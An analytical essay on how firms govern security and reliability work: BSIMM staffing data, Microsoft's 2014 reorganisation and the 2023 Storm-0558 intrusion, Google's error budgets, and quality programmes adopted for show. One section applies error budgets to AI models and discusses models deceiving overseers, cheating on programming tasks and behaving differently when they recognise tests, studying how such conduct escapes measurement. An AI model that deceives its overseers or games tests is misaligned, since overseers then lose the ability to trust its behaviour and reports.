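Central security groups are small. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) counted about 3,600 specialists and 270,000 developers in 130 firms, or one specialist for every 75 developers. The average was similar in earlier editions, at one for every 73 in 2019 and one for every 75 in the edition before that, according to Security Boulevard. At one for every 75, a specialist who did nothing but help developers would have about half an hour a week for each. The specialists in the 2023 report also shared about 97,000 applications, or about 27 each.

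The firms also had 7,500 *security champions*, mostly developers and testers who are interested in security and help their colleagues with it. Including them, the firms had one person with some security role for every 24 developers. The specialists may not all work in one corporate team. *Exploring the Shift*, an academic article, notes that a company can instead spread them across its engineering departments.

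BSIMM does not ask exactly which functions stayed central, but most of them have a close match on its list. The figures are for BSIMM16, except that the one for incident response comes from the 2023 edition:

| Function | Closest activity in the survey | Firms that do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards** | Create security standards | 74% |
| **Training** | Conduct security awareness training | 55% |
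| **Incident response** | Run an incident response team or work with one | 90% |
| **Adversarial testing** | Hire outside penetration testers | 86% |
| **Cryptographic review** | Review security features | 80% |
| **Study of new attack classes** | Have a research group that develops new attack methods | 23% |
| **Exceptions** | Enforce security checkpoints and track exceptions | 64% |
| **Sign-off** | Require security sign-off before release | 56% |

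BSIMM counts an activity if the central group either does it or helps others do it, so these percentages probably overstate how much of the work the specialists do themselves.

### Why these functions resisted transfer

Standards are useful because every team follows the same ones. A team that wrote its own could make them fit the code it already had, and other teams whose products relied on that code would have to guess what the code guaranteed. Someone also has to decide when a new rule is worth the work it creates for thousands of developers, as Lipner did at Microsoft. No single product team does all of that work or sees all of the benefit.

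Training has changed more than the other functions. BSIMM16 reports a move from traditional courses towards short lessons given when a developer needs them, and towards open channels where developers can ask experts questions. About 41% of firms have such channels. Tools now do some of the teaching, but specialists still write the lessons and answer the questions.

Incident response takes practice, and a single product team may go years without a serious attack. A company-wide group handles enough incidents to stay in practice, and it can recognize when odd events in different products are the work of the same intruder. An attacker who steals an employee's login can move between products, so a response limited to one team's product may leave the attacker with access to others.

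Adversarial testing depends on people who don't share the developers' assumptions. A developer who assumed that users would never send a program a negative number will probably not test it with one. Specialists who have advised a team for years have the same problem, which may be one reason so many firms hire outsiders. Microsoft's failed attempt to turn its Windows staff into penetration testers suggests that skill matters as well.

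Cryptographic mistakes are hard for developers to notice because a program that signs messages with an old or stolen key still works normally for users and passes every ordinary test. Cryptography also rests on mathematics that few developers have studied, and the sociologist Andrew Abbott thought that abstract knowledge of this kind let an occupation hold on to its work. Some cryptographic problems have deadlines that no product team would set for itself, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt it. Microsoft says in *Securing our future* (2026) that it aims to move its critical products to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029 and that it now measures engineering teams on this work.

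Studying new classes of attack is the rarest function on the list, and even central groups seldom do it. A product team that spent a month on an attack nobody had used yet would have little to show for it at the next release, and most of the benefit would go to other teams. Black Duck saw almost no growth in this work for several editions, then a jump starting with the 2022 edition. Firms without a research group probably rely on published research and their scanner vendors.

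Specialists kept responsibility for exceptions and sign-off mainly because a team that approves its own release has a conflict of interest. Exceptions also add up, and only a central record can show the total. Ten teams may each have a good reason to postpone the same fix without knowing that the others have postponed it too.

But fewer central groups have kept this authority than the table first suggests. In BSIMM16, 100 of the 111 firms had security checkpoints but only 71 enforced them, so at least 29 had checkpoints they did not enforce. Design review was also divided, with specialists leading it at 36 firms and engineering teams leading the analysis of a product's design at 17.

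### Microsoft breaks up its central group

In September 2014 Microsoft stopped running its Trustworthy Computing group as a separate unit. The group had helped write the company's security and privacy policies and had overseen its monthly security updates. MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff* reports that the engineers went to the Cloud & Enterprise division and the policy staff to Legal and Corporate Affairs. According to GeekWire, the engineers would report to Scott Guthrie, who ran the cloud division, and the policy staff to Brad Smith, the general counsel. Microsoft laid off about 2,100 people across the company in that round, including an "undisclosed number" from the group, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014).

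Some of the press treated this as a closure. John Lambert, a manager in the group, replied that the SDL, penetration testing and the team that handles vulnerability reports were "just under a new roof". Scott Charney, who led Trustworthy Computing, wrote on Microsoft's website that he had designed the changes himself and that they did not mean the company cared less about security.

Charney's main argument, which is also the one behind DevSecOps, was that security processes built for boxed products were not enough for cloud services. He added that Microsoft now faced attackers backed by governments. He expected security staff to decide faster and with clearer accountability if they worked in the engineering division that mattered most for the cloud. He still wanted some central tools and oversight but thought they were "simply not sufficient". He also wrote that Trustworthy Computing would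 keep its company-wide responsibility for the SDL and for Operational Security Assurance, a programme for running online services securely.

Christopher Budd, who had worked in Microsoft's response centre for about a decade, supported the change. In *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos 2014), he said that having security staff in the business from the start avoids the frustration of a separate group that keeps asking for changes. He also said that the separate group began in 2008, and he thought most of Microsoft's security improvements came earlier. If he was right, Microsoft made most of those improvements without a standalone group, though it did have a central team and a compulsory process. An outside commentator in SecurityWeek said that even Microsoft had already streamlined the heavy SDL procedures of five years before.

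Budd's point about frustration also shows a weakness in the new arrangement. A reviewer who can delay a release will sometimes frustrate the team that wants to ship it. The SDL staff now belonged to a division that sold products they had to judge, and they were still responsible for standards in every other division. Charney did not explain who would settle disputes between them and their new division.

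### The 2023 intrusion

Nearly nine years later, a group of hackers read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The US government asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and industry experts, to investigate. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board assessed that the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, were affiliated with China.

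When someone logs in to email, Microsoft's identity system issues a *token*, a small piece of data that proves who the person is. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore make tokens in other people's names. The intrusion was possible because of several mistakes that built on one another:

1. Microsoft created a signing key for consumer accounts in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021.
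2. Staff replaced old consumer keys by hand, while the system for business accounts did it automatically. After a replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no alarm to warn anyone that a key was getting old.
3. Storm-0558 obtained the 2016 key. Microsoft had 46 theories about how, and still did not know which was right when the board finished its review.
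4. A consumer key should not have opened business accounts. But Microsoft had begun to list the keys of both systems in one place, without properly updating the software components that its teams and partners used to check tokens. The mail service accepted tokens signed with either kind of key.

Together these gave the hackers access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They entered the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered them using detailed logs it had paid extra for and a rule it had written to flag unusual mailbox access.

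The mistakes closely match the functions that central groups usually keep. Teams checked tokens with many different components, which made it harder to enforce one correct method. The old key was the kind of cryptographic fault that no user would notice. Stopping the key replacements amounted to an untracked security exception with no end date. The attack also had a precedent, since researchers have linked Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, after which Google rebuilt its identity system. Google now records most of the tokens it issues, so it can reject a forged token that has a valid signature but no record of being issued.

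The board interviewed the major US cloud providers and found that the others had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Each control it recommended was already in use by at least one large provider, so its criticism did not rest only on hindsight. The board also criticised Microsoft for waiting more than six months to correct a public explanation of the theft that the company knew to be wrong.

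The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that the company had drifted from the standard Gates set in his 2002 memo. It did not attribute the drift to the 2014 reorganisation, which its report never mentions.

The dates do not settle whether the reorganisation contributed to the lapse. Microsoft stopped replacing the keys in 2021, seven years after the reorganisation, but it had designed the consumer identity system more than 20 years before the board's report, and the system had relied on manual replacement from the start. The 2021 decision also involved a trade-off between security and reliability, because replacing keys had caused an outage. A strong central group might have insisted on a date for resuming, but it might equally have lost the argument or never heard about the decision.

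### Central authority returns

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. The board wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee such work themselves and to hold senior managers responsible for it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security improvements over new cloud features, much as the company had paused Windows development in 2002.

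Microsoft then appointed a deputy chief information security officer for each engineering division, set up a governance council for security across the company, and made security part of every employee's performance review. By July 2026 it also had a central register of security risks, and more than 99% of full-time employees had completed mandatory training.

Microsoft reports its own progress. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the initiative's objectives had reached their targets, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. The company's other figures from that month include:

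- Logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) protected 99.97% of pairings between a user and a device.
- Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources.
- Default settings stopped 83% of the automated pipelines that build its software from downloading components from unapproved sources.
- Security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings from an AI system that looks for weaknesses in cloud services.

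Most of these figures measure how widely Microsoft has applied a control, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether intruders now find it harder to get in. Even where the percentages are high, a determined attacker needs only one gap. In January 2024, two months after announcing the initiative, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had broken into its corporate email. That was too early to count against the initiative. The board was troubled by the case but did not investigate it.

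The new structure differs from both earlier ones:

| | 2004 | 2014 | Secure Future Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where specialists work** | In one central team | Mainly in the cloud division, with policy staff in the legal department | Across the company, with a deputy security chief in every engineering division and a council above them |
| **What they oversee** | Software that Microsoft sells | That software and the running of online services | Software, online services, and Microsoft's own logins and networks |
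| **How the company enforces their rules** | Compulsory tasks and a final review | The same process, run from inside one division | Performance reviews, a central risk register and default settings, along with the final review |

In 2004 Microsoft concentrated security authority at the point of release. That suits a product that customers install and keep for years, but a review before release could not have caught the problem with the 2016 key, which was probably sound when Microsoft created it and became dangerous because it stayed in use. The Secure Future Initiative checks running systems continuously, so it has at least some chance of catching such a fault.

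Both the 2014 change and the current one put specialists inside engineering divisions. In 2014, Microsoft put most of them in a single division and relied on it to handle security for everyone else. Now each division has a deputy, and the risk register lets people outside the division see which problems its managers have chosen to accept. Default settings, like memory-safe languages, also take some decisions away from developers.

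Performance reviews affect the duty more directly than Gates's memo did because they give managers a reason to protect time for security work. But reviews also reward work that managers can see, which may be completed training more often than careful design. The deputies' authority is harder to judge from outside. A deputy who works with a division's managers every day may come to see its deadlines as they do, and Microsoft's July 2026 summaries do not explain what happens when a deputy objects to a release that the division's head wants to go ahead with.

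## Error budgets as a source of authority for reliability specialists

Google's reliability engineers can slow down a product without arguing over each release. They and the developers agree beforehand how much failure is acceptable, and releases stop when the service reaches that limit. The agreement covers outages and errors rather than security, but it addresses the same conflict that Microsoft's deputy security chiefs face.

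### Developers, operators and the fight over releases

Companies traditionally had developers write software and separate system administrators run it. Developers wanted users to have new features quickly, and administrators wanted nothing to break while they were on call. Google attributes about 70% of outages to changes in a running system, so these aims conflict at nearly every release. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's first book on site reliability, administrators set up launch reviews, some of which checked for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded with fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates", or split up the product so that fewer features needed a review.

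In 2003 Google put Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, in charge of a team of seven that ran its services. He built the team around people who could write software and would rather automate a repetitive task than do it by hand. This approach became *site reliability engineering* (SRE), and its practitioners are called SREs. Google limits their routine operational work to half their time and sends any excess back to the developers.

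Hiring different people did not remove the conflict, because Google still judged developers largely on how fast they released and SREs on how reliable the service was. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, developers also knew more about the work that went into a release, while SREs knew more about how the live service was behaving. Teams usually reached an informal compromise, but it could depend on who was better at negotiating.

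### From a measurement to a budget

Google replaced the haggling with three quantities:

- A **service level indicator** (SLI) measures how well the service is working, usually as the number of good events divided by all events. An example is the share of requests that succeed.
- A **service level objective** (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a set period, such as 99.9% over 30 days.
- The **error budget** is the amount of failure that the target allows, or 1 − SLO.

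A 99.9% target leaves an error budget of 0.1%. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service can be completely down for 43.2 of them. If it receives 10 million requests in that time, 10,000 can fail. Google usually counts requests, because a service that runs in many places is rarely down everywhere at once. Each extra nine in the target cuts the budget to a tenth:

| Target | Total outage allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed in 10 million requests |
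|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 100 |

Google argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the exceptions. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. Perfection is also expensive. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising its target from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than $900. Deming's rule for inspecting parts is based on the same kind of comparison.

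SREs also need to know how fast a service is using its budget. The *burn rate* is the current error rate divided by the error rate that the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. The share of the budget that a failure uses is:

burn rate × hours / 720

One hour at a burn rate of 14.4 therefore uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the monthly budget. At that rate, the whole budget would be gone in 50 hours, and a service with a 99.9% target would be failing 1.44% of its requests. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends calling an engineer immediately when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. A failure that uses 10% in three days can wait until the next working day.

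### What an error budget policy contains

A budget has no effect on releases until somebody decides what happens when it runs out. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, wrote a model policy for an imaginary online game that receives a million requests every four weeks and has a 99.9% target. Combined with the advice in Google's *Implementing SLOs*, it works like this:

1. **Approval.** The product manager, the developers and the SREs must all accept the policy. If one of them refuses, they go back and change the target or the way they measure it. Thurgood's policy also has a named approver and a date for review about a year later.
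2. **Counting.** Monitoring software counts the failures in the preceding four weeks. The game can have 1,000.
3. **Early warning.** If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, which is 200 failures here, the team must write an analysis of what went wrong and give at least one fix top priority.
4. **Freeze.** If failures exceed the budget, all changes and releases stop until the service is back within its target. Security fixes and repairs for top-priority faults are exempt.
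5. **Repair.** If the team's own bug or mistake used up the budget, it must work on reliability. It may carry on with new features if the cause was, for example, a network problem across the whole company.
6. **Disputes.** The chief technology officer settles any disagreement about the calculation or the action it requires.

Thurgood's policy lists its exceptions in advance, and neither the developers nor the SREs can grant new ones. A team that wanted one would have to persuade the chief technology officer. *Implementing SLOs* is more lenient. If the parties disagree about applying the policy after the budget has run out, it sends them back to the approval stage, which could reopen the whole argument when a launch is already waiting.

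Long freezes are another weakness. If the game lost 1,200 requests in one morning, that morning would count against it for four weeks, even if the developers fixed the bug by lunchtime. Google Cloud (2018) conceded that a month-long freeze "may not be acceptable" and suggested that a team at least slow its releases drastically. A budget that resets each quarter would avoid some long freezes, but an outage on the last day of a quarter would then have almost no consequences.

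Everyday errors use some of the budget too. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) applies a Google team's policy to invented scenarios and assumes that background errors alone use half the budget of a 99.9% service, which would leave less than 22 minutes a month for a total outage.

### Accepting a service and handing it back

SREs can also decline to run a service. Google generally has fewer than one SRE for every ten developers, so some teams that want their help have to run their own services. Before SREs accept a service, they carry out a *production readiness review*. One to three of them agree on targets with the developers, study recent incidents and go through a checklist, which might include whether an update reaches too much of the system at once. Both teams then fix the most important problems, and the reviewers train the other SREs who will run the service.

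Developers have a reason to cooperate, since the SREs will do most of the operational work afterwards. But the reviews are slow, and Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* reports that each service typically occupied two or three SREs for two or three quarters. Google therefore began to build good practice into shared software, so that new services would meet many of the requirements from the start. The reviews can also spread the technique to teams that will never have their own SREs. An engineer writing for USENIX, a computing association, describes using them to share expertise with as many development teams as possible.

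SREs can hand a service back to its developers if it creates too much work. Google's *Being On-Call* describes this as "giving back the pager". The developers alone then answer emergency calls until the service meets the SREs' standards. Google says this is rare and usually temporary, but the possibility gives developers a reason to ship reliable software, since they may otherwise have to get up at night to repair it.

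Google's *SRE Engagement Model* describes two services that SREs permanently handed over. One was a set of tools for fighting abuse of Google's products. Its developers needed to deploy new protections quickly during attacks, but the SREs kept asking for more analysis of the side effects. Over several years, Google created an infrastructure team among the developers, and the SREs taught it to run large services. The team then rebuilt the system so that new features rarely affected the underlying infrastructure. SREs no longer had to vet each feature, and Google says reliability did not suffer.

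The other service was a data analysis pipeline that brought in a lot of revenue. Its developers moved their effort to a replacement while the SREs kept the old system running, and after a decade of cooperation the two sides could no longer work together. Google disbanded two SRE teams and gave the developers control of both systems. The developers knew the software better and could fix problems faster, but they had little time to learn how to operate it, and Google acknowledges that this caused some harm. The abuse-fighting team had been able to learn and redesign before it took over.

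### Authority without a veto

Under an error budget, an SRE doesn't have to convince anyone that a particular release is dangerous. Developers can release while some of the budget remains, even if the SREs would rather they waited. Once the budget is used up, releases are frozen, including any that the SREs consider harmless. SREs give up their say over individual releases in exchange for a rule that managers have already accepted. Microsoft's security reviewers, by contrast, had to make their case again for each product.

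The budget also gives developers a reason to be careful, since an outage now costs them time in which they could have released new features. Google expects them to ask for more testing themselves when the budget is nearly gone. For this to work, four conditions have to hold:

- **Failures are measurable.** Google relies on its monitoring system as a neutral party, so neither side keeps the score.
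- **Both sides agree on the target in advance.** Google lets a team loosen its target later if it is having trouble launching features. That makes sense if users haven't minded the failures, but it can also be a way to escape the rule.
- **Small failures are tolerable.** They have to accumulate for a while before anyone acts on the total.
- **Managers enforce the freeze.** Google concedes that developers might not accept one unless their management requires it, and that careful behaviour depends on SREs having the authority to stop launches.

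An error budget lets specialists use authority that managers have already granted, but it gives them none if managers back down at the first important launch. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* notes that error budgets can work without a separate SRE team, which fits the view that the authority comes from managers. Without specialists, though, it is less clear who will object when a team ignores its budget.

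### How often firms enforce the budget

Evidence on enforcement is scarce, and most detailed accounts come from Google's own engineers. *Site Reliability Engineering*, the Google book that introduced many of these rules, now has a completely rewritten edition, so Google's current practice may differ.

McCoy and Forsgren's *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (2020), which Google helped produce, found that 46% of firms used service level objectives (SLOs), and that 40% of those had done so for a year or less. *The SRE Report 2026* by Catchpoint, which sells monitoring tools, found that 24% of respondents' teams used SLOs or error budgets to detect or reduce slowdowns, while 67% used dashboards or alerts. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure does not show that SLOs became less common.

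Neither figure measures how often firms freeze releases. A firm can display its error budget for years without delaying a release. Google warns that SLOs become just another number to report unless a firm commits to acting on them.

Catchpoint's other results give a rough idea of how common that commitment is. Only 21% of respondents said their organisation treated reliability as a formal business measure, while 38% said that only engineering and operations teams tracked it. A freeze delays features that managers elsewhere in the company are waiting for, and they are unlikely to accept the delay because of a metric they don't follow. Enforced error budgets are therefore probably a minority practice, but the surveys cannot confirm this.

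### Error budgets for AI models

Some failures of AI models could have an error budget. Suppose a developer decides that no more than 20 in every million conversations may contain an answer that breaks its policy on harassment. If users have 50 million conversations a month, the budget is 1,000 violations a month. When the model exceeds it, the developer could stop releasing new versions until the rate comes down.

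Counting these violations is harder than counting failed web requests because somebody has to judge each answer. If reviewers read 100,000 conversations at random, they should find about 2 violations at the target rate and about 4 if the true rate is twice as high. But at the doubled rate, they would still find 2 or fewer by chance about 24% of the time. A sample of 2 million conversations would make the two rates much easier to tell apart, with about 40 violations against 80, but only software could review that many. If the software wrongly flagged one acceptable conversation in every 1,000, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real violation at the target rate, and people would have to sort them out.

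Other properties of a model fit the conditions less well:

| Failure | Can the developer count it? | Does an error budget suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| The service is down or too slow | Yes, automatically | Yes |
| The model refuses harmless requests | Yes, from samples that people review | Yes |
| The model breaks a policy on harassment | Yes, with software and human checks | Yes, if each violation does limited harm |
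| The model cheats on programming tasks | Partly, where tests or monitoring catch it | As an early warning |
| The model gives real help with a biological weapon | Poorly, since users may hide their purpose | No, because one case could be too many |
| The model tries to deceive its overseers | Only when they notice | No |

No large AI developer appears to have published a rule that stops model releases when safety failures in deployed models exceed an agreed limit. The developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025 did so because of risks they could not rule out before release, whereas an error budget responds to failures that have already happened.

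Deception is especially unsuitable for an error budget because a successful attempt looks like normal behaviour in the records. If the recorded count falls, the model may be deceiving people less often or doing it better. Rare events also make poor budgets, even when the records are accurate. Google gives the example of a service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% target. The target allows about seven failures in 30 days, so a single failure uses 13.9% of the budget. Google also notes that where each request matters a great deal, an alert after the failure comes too late.

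Google's suggestions for such services only partly help with AI. One is to generate artificial requests, which for AI would be test conversations that give the model a chance to deceive someone. If the model never tried to in 10,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% limit). For a model with a million similar conversations a day, that would be up to 300 attempts daily. This limit also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Google warns that successful artificial requests hide faults that affect only real users, and a model that recognises tests could cause the same problem.

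Google also suggests combining several small services into one measurement, but if an AI developer combined different types of violation this way, a few cases of deception would be hard to notice among thousands of ordinary violations. Google's advice to reduce the harm from a single failure is more useful here. For example, an AI developer can require a person's approval before a model deletes data or sends money.

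Developers could still borrow the idea of agreeing on the response in advance. One confirmed attempt at deception could automatically pause the model's release and start an investigation, much as Google thinks it may make sense to investigate every failed request when each is valuable. Unlike an error budget, this rule would not allow for a certain number of failures. Someone outside the training team would need to decide whether a suspicious case was really deception, because the team would have an interest in the answer.

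## Quality systems adopted for show

Sociologists use the term *ceremonial adoption* when an organisation takes on the documents and titles of a practice but its daily work stays the same, as when a firm displays an error budget but never freezes a release. They also call this *decoupling*, because the official structure loses its connection with the work. Researchers had many chances to study it in total quality management (TQM), since many American companies and hospitals announced quality programmes in the 1980s and 1990s.

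### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have such elaborate formal structures of departments, job titles, goals and written procedures. The usual answer was that complicated work needs coordination. But earlier researchers had found that organisations often broke their own rules and never carried out many of their decisions, so coordination could not be the whole explanation.

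Meyer and Rowan added a second explanation, legitimacy. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion establish what a responsible organisation ought to have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organisation that has these things looks competent, attracts resources more easily and can defend itself against claims of negligence, whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan called the shared beliefs behind such programmes "myths" because people take them for granted without checking the results.

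General rules often fit particular work badly. A compulsory curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room, for example. Managers who enforce such a rule strictly may harm the work, and managers who check closely will produce a public record of how far the work departs from the rule. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations escape by keeping the rule and the work apart:

- They delegate the work to professionals and don't look at it closely.
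- They set vague goals, or count activity instead of results. Hospitals, in one of the article's examples, "treat, not cure, patients".
- They discard data on performance or make it hard to see.
- They neglect to carry out programmes and turn inspections into rituals.
- They leave staff to solve practical problems informally.

A quality system can be kept up for show without anyone lying. Managers and staff assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and people who have publicly committed to a programme often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. Inspection threatens this arrangement because it can uncover failures and implies that good faith is not enough. Meyer and Rowan observed that the US federal government evaluated social programmes it only partly controlled, but usually not the ones it controlled completely.

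They expected decoupling to be more common where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect every car, but it would be much harder to prove in court that a school had produced a defective graduate. They grouped research and development units with schools because the units' methods are uncertain and their output is hard to judge.

AI developers resemble both the car makers and the schools. Users soon notice whether a model writes good code, but they can't tell whether it would deceive its overseers. Meyer and Rowan's theory therefore predicts that one company may manage its models' usefulness tightly and their safety loosely. Meyer and Rowan's article illustrates its propositions with examples but does not test them, so the case for applying the theory anywhere depends on later studies.

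### Policies without practice, and practice without results

Staff can also follow a policy faithfully and still not achieve what it was for. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, separated this problem from the one Meyer and Rowan had described. In *symbolic adoption*, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out. In *symbolic implementation*, it carries out the policy, but the work has little to do with the goal. Each can happen in a factory, a software company or an AI company:

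| | Symbolic adoption | Symbolic implementation |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory** | A control chart hangs on the wall and nobody plots the measurements | Workers plot a measurement that has no bearing on defects |
| **Software company** | Releases must pass a security checkpoint, but nobody enforces it | Developers clear every scanner alert while the serious flaws lie in the design |
| **AI company** | The safety policy requires a test and the team skips it | The team runs the test, but the model recognises it and behaves differently |

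Bromley and Powell wrote that demands for accountability and transparency were putting growing pressure on organisations to follow their own policies. This pressure works best against symbolic adoption, because an auditor can check whether staff did what the document requires. Detecting symbolic implementation takes evidence about results, and an auditor without it may make matters worse by insisting on more of a useless task.

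Managers don't always intend the gap between policy and practice. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended. An AI company that tells several training teams to "do safety testing" and lets each decide what that means could end up with a similar unplanned gap.

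### Early and late adopters of TQM

If organisations adopt a practice partly to look respectable, their reasons for adopting it should change as it spreads. The first adopters gain little approval from it, so they probably have a problem to solve. Once the practice is common, others may adopt it to avoid looking backward.

*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used surveys and existing records on more than 2,700 US hospitals to examine how closely each hospital's version of total quality management matched the normal pattern among other adopters. Early adopters tended to adapt the programme to their own needs and gained efficiency, while later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy.

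Hospitals' contacts with each other, through alliances or larger hospital systems, mattered too. The researchers expected that having more partners with TQM would lead late adopters to conform more and early adopters to conform less. A plausible reason is that early adopters used their contacts to learn what might work for them, while later ones used them to find out what was expected. AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, a summary of the study, reports strong support for this framework. It also lists the hypothesis that conformity would go with lower efficiency.

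The sample is large enough that the pattern is probably not due to chance, but the study has two limits. A hospital can adopt a standard programme and still do the quality work it calls for. Hospitals also chose when to adopt, and those with the most waste to remove may have started first. Later hospitals would then have gained less because they had less to fix.

More recently, *The Sequence of Isomorphism* (Seyfried, Döring and Ansmann, 2021) drew on two surveys about quality management, one of universities and one of hospitals. It found that early adopters were more likely to have practical reasons, while late adopters were more likely to be responding to institutional pressure.

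### What managers reported and what employees saw

Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management*, followed TQM inside five organisations through interviews, documents and observation. He found a cycle:

1. Managers hear success stories about TQM from elsewhere.
2. They use those stories to design their own programme.
3. They filter what happens in the programme and present it as another success story.
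4. Other managers hear it, and the general picture of TQM becomes more optimistic than the experience behind it.

*The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* draws on interviews with between 9 and 16 people in each of five organisations, according to AcaWiki's summary. The summary also says that people struggled with the technical side of TQM because they did not know what it was and found the statistics intimidating. A company that kept the slogans and dropped the control charts did the opposite of what Deming advised. Five organisations are too few to show how often this happened, but the cycle is a reason to discount managers' accounts of their own success. The same caution applies to what Microsoft and Google staff wrote about their companies' methods.

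Boiral (2003), in *ISO 9000*, found that employees often gave only superficial support to quality management systems based on a family of international standards. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standards, and many customers ask suppliers for a certificate. Boiral thought commercial interests encouraged uncritical statements about the standards, so he conducted almost 50 interviews outside the workplace. Attitudes varied widely and were often critical.

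Boiral sorted the people he interviewed into ceremonial integrators, quality enthusiasts and dissidents. The enthusiasts often sounded like Zbaracki's managers, but the others did not share their rhetoric of success, so a visitor who speaks only to enthusiasts will get the wrong picture of a company. Boiral's method probably makes his interviews more candid than a company's own survey would be, but his sample is too small to show how common each attitude is.

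Boiral (2007), in *Corporate greening through ISO 14001*, studied nine Canadian organisations certified to the equivalent environmental standard and again found a tendency towards ceremonial behaviour. Environmental results are at least partly measurable, which suggests that easier measurement alone doesn't prevent certification from becoming ceremonial.

Kolesar, who wanted TQM to succeed, saw a similar gap between announcements and practice. When the American quality movement was barely a decade old, he wrote that too many companies with TQM banners were practising "partial quality management", and that this gap endangered the whole movement. Managers still had a reason to announce TQM programmes. Staw and Epstein (2000) found that companies associated with popular management techniques were more admired and paid their chief executives more, although they did not perform better economically.

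### Whether real adoption paid

Adopting a quality programme only for show matters more if real adoption works, and evidence from hospitals suggests that it sometimes did. Shortell, O'Brien and colleagues (1995), in *Assessing the impact of continuous quality improvement/total quality management*, surveyed up to 61 US hospitals about their culture, their quality programmes and how far they had put those programmes into practice. Hospitals that had gone further reported better outcomes for patients, but these were perceived outcomes, and people who have worked hard on a programme may be inclined to think it helped.

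*Total quality management* (1995), a review of the hospital research published in the same year, found little evidence that TQM improved hospitals' competitiveness or their operational or financial performance. Both findings can be right. If many hospitals adopted TQM only on paper, comparing all adopters with other hospitals would hide a benefit that only those that put it into practice received.

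Many management researchers accept that TQM improves company performance, but any comparison between adopters and other companies faces a *selection effect*. Companies choose whether to adopt, and the ones that do may already differ from the rest. Suppose that a quality certificate has no effect at all. Of 400 companies, half are well managed and grow by 6% a year, and half are badly managed and grow by 2%. Good managers are more likely to seek the certificate:

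| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| **Well managed (6% growth)** | 120 | 80 |
| **Badly managed (2% growth)** | 40 | 160 |
| **Average growth** | 5.0% | 3.3% |

Certified companies grow 1.7 percentage points faster, even though the certificate has no effect. The difference would disappear if a researcher could compare equally well-managed companies, but management quality is hard to observe. A researcher can instead match each certified company with an uncertified one of similar size in the same industry, or check whether the two were already growing at different rates before certification. Neither method helps if a new chief executive introduces the certificate and several useful reforms in the same year.

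Studying award winners makes selection bias worse, because judges may choose winners partly for their results. Rosett and Rosett (1999), in *Characteristics of TQM*, interviewed 75 employees at 15 firms that had won a quality competition or reached its final. The interviews can show what such firms do, including how they train and promote people, but not whether these practices caused the firms' success, since firms that did the same things and failed were never in the sample.

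Selection also makes it harder to conclude that real adoption improves a company's performance. A company with capable managers and spare money can change its daily work more easily, and it would probably have done well anyway. The best comparison would be between companies with similar resources that adopted the same programme, some of which carried it out and some of which did not.

### Signs that separate real adoption from show

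Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that a ceremonial programme has to avoid disturbing daily work or producing evidence that would embarrass the organisation. Signs of real adoption should therefore include occasional disruption to that work and some embarrassing evidence.

A quality system affects work most clearly when someone can stop that work. Unenforced checkpoints like those in the BSIMM survey have no such effect. But a veto that nobody has used is hard to interpret, because the work may have been good. If a working gate would stop one release in ten, the chance that it stops none is about 59% over 5 releases, 12% over 20 and 1.5% over 40. A company that releases software every week can soon tell whether its gate works, while one that releases a few large products a year may not be able to tell for a decade.

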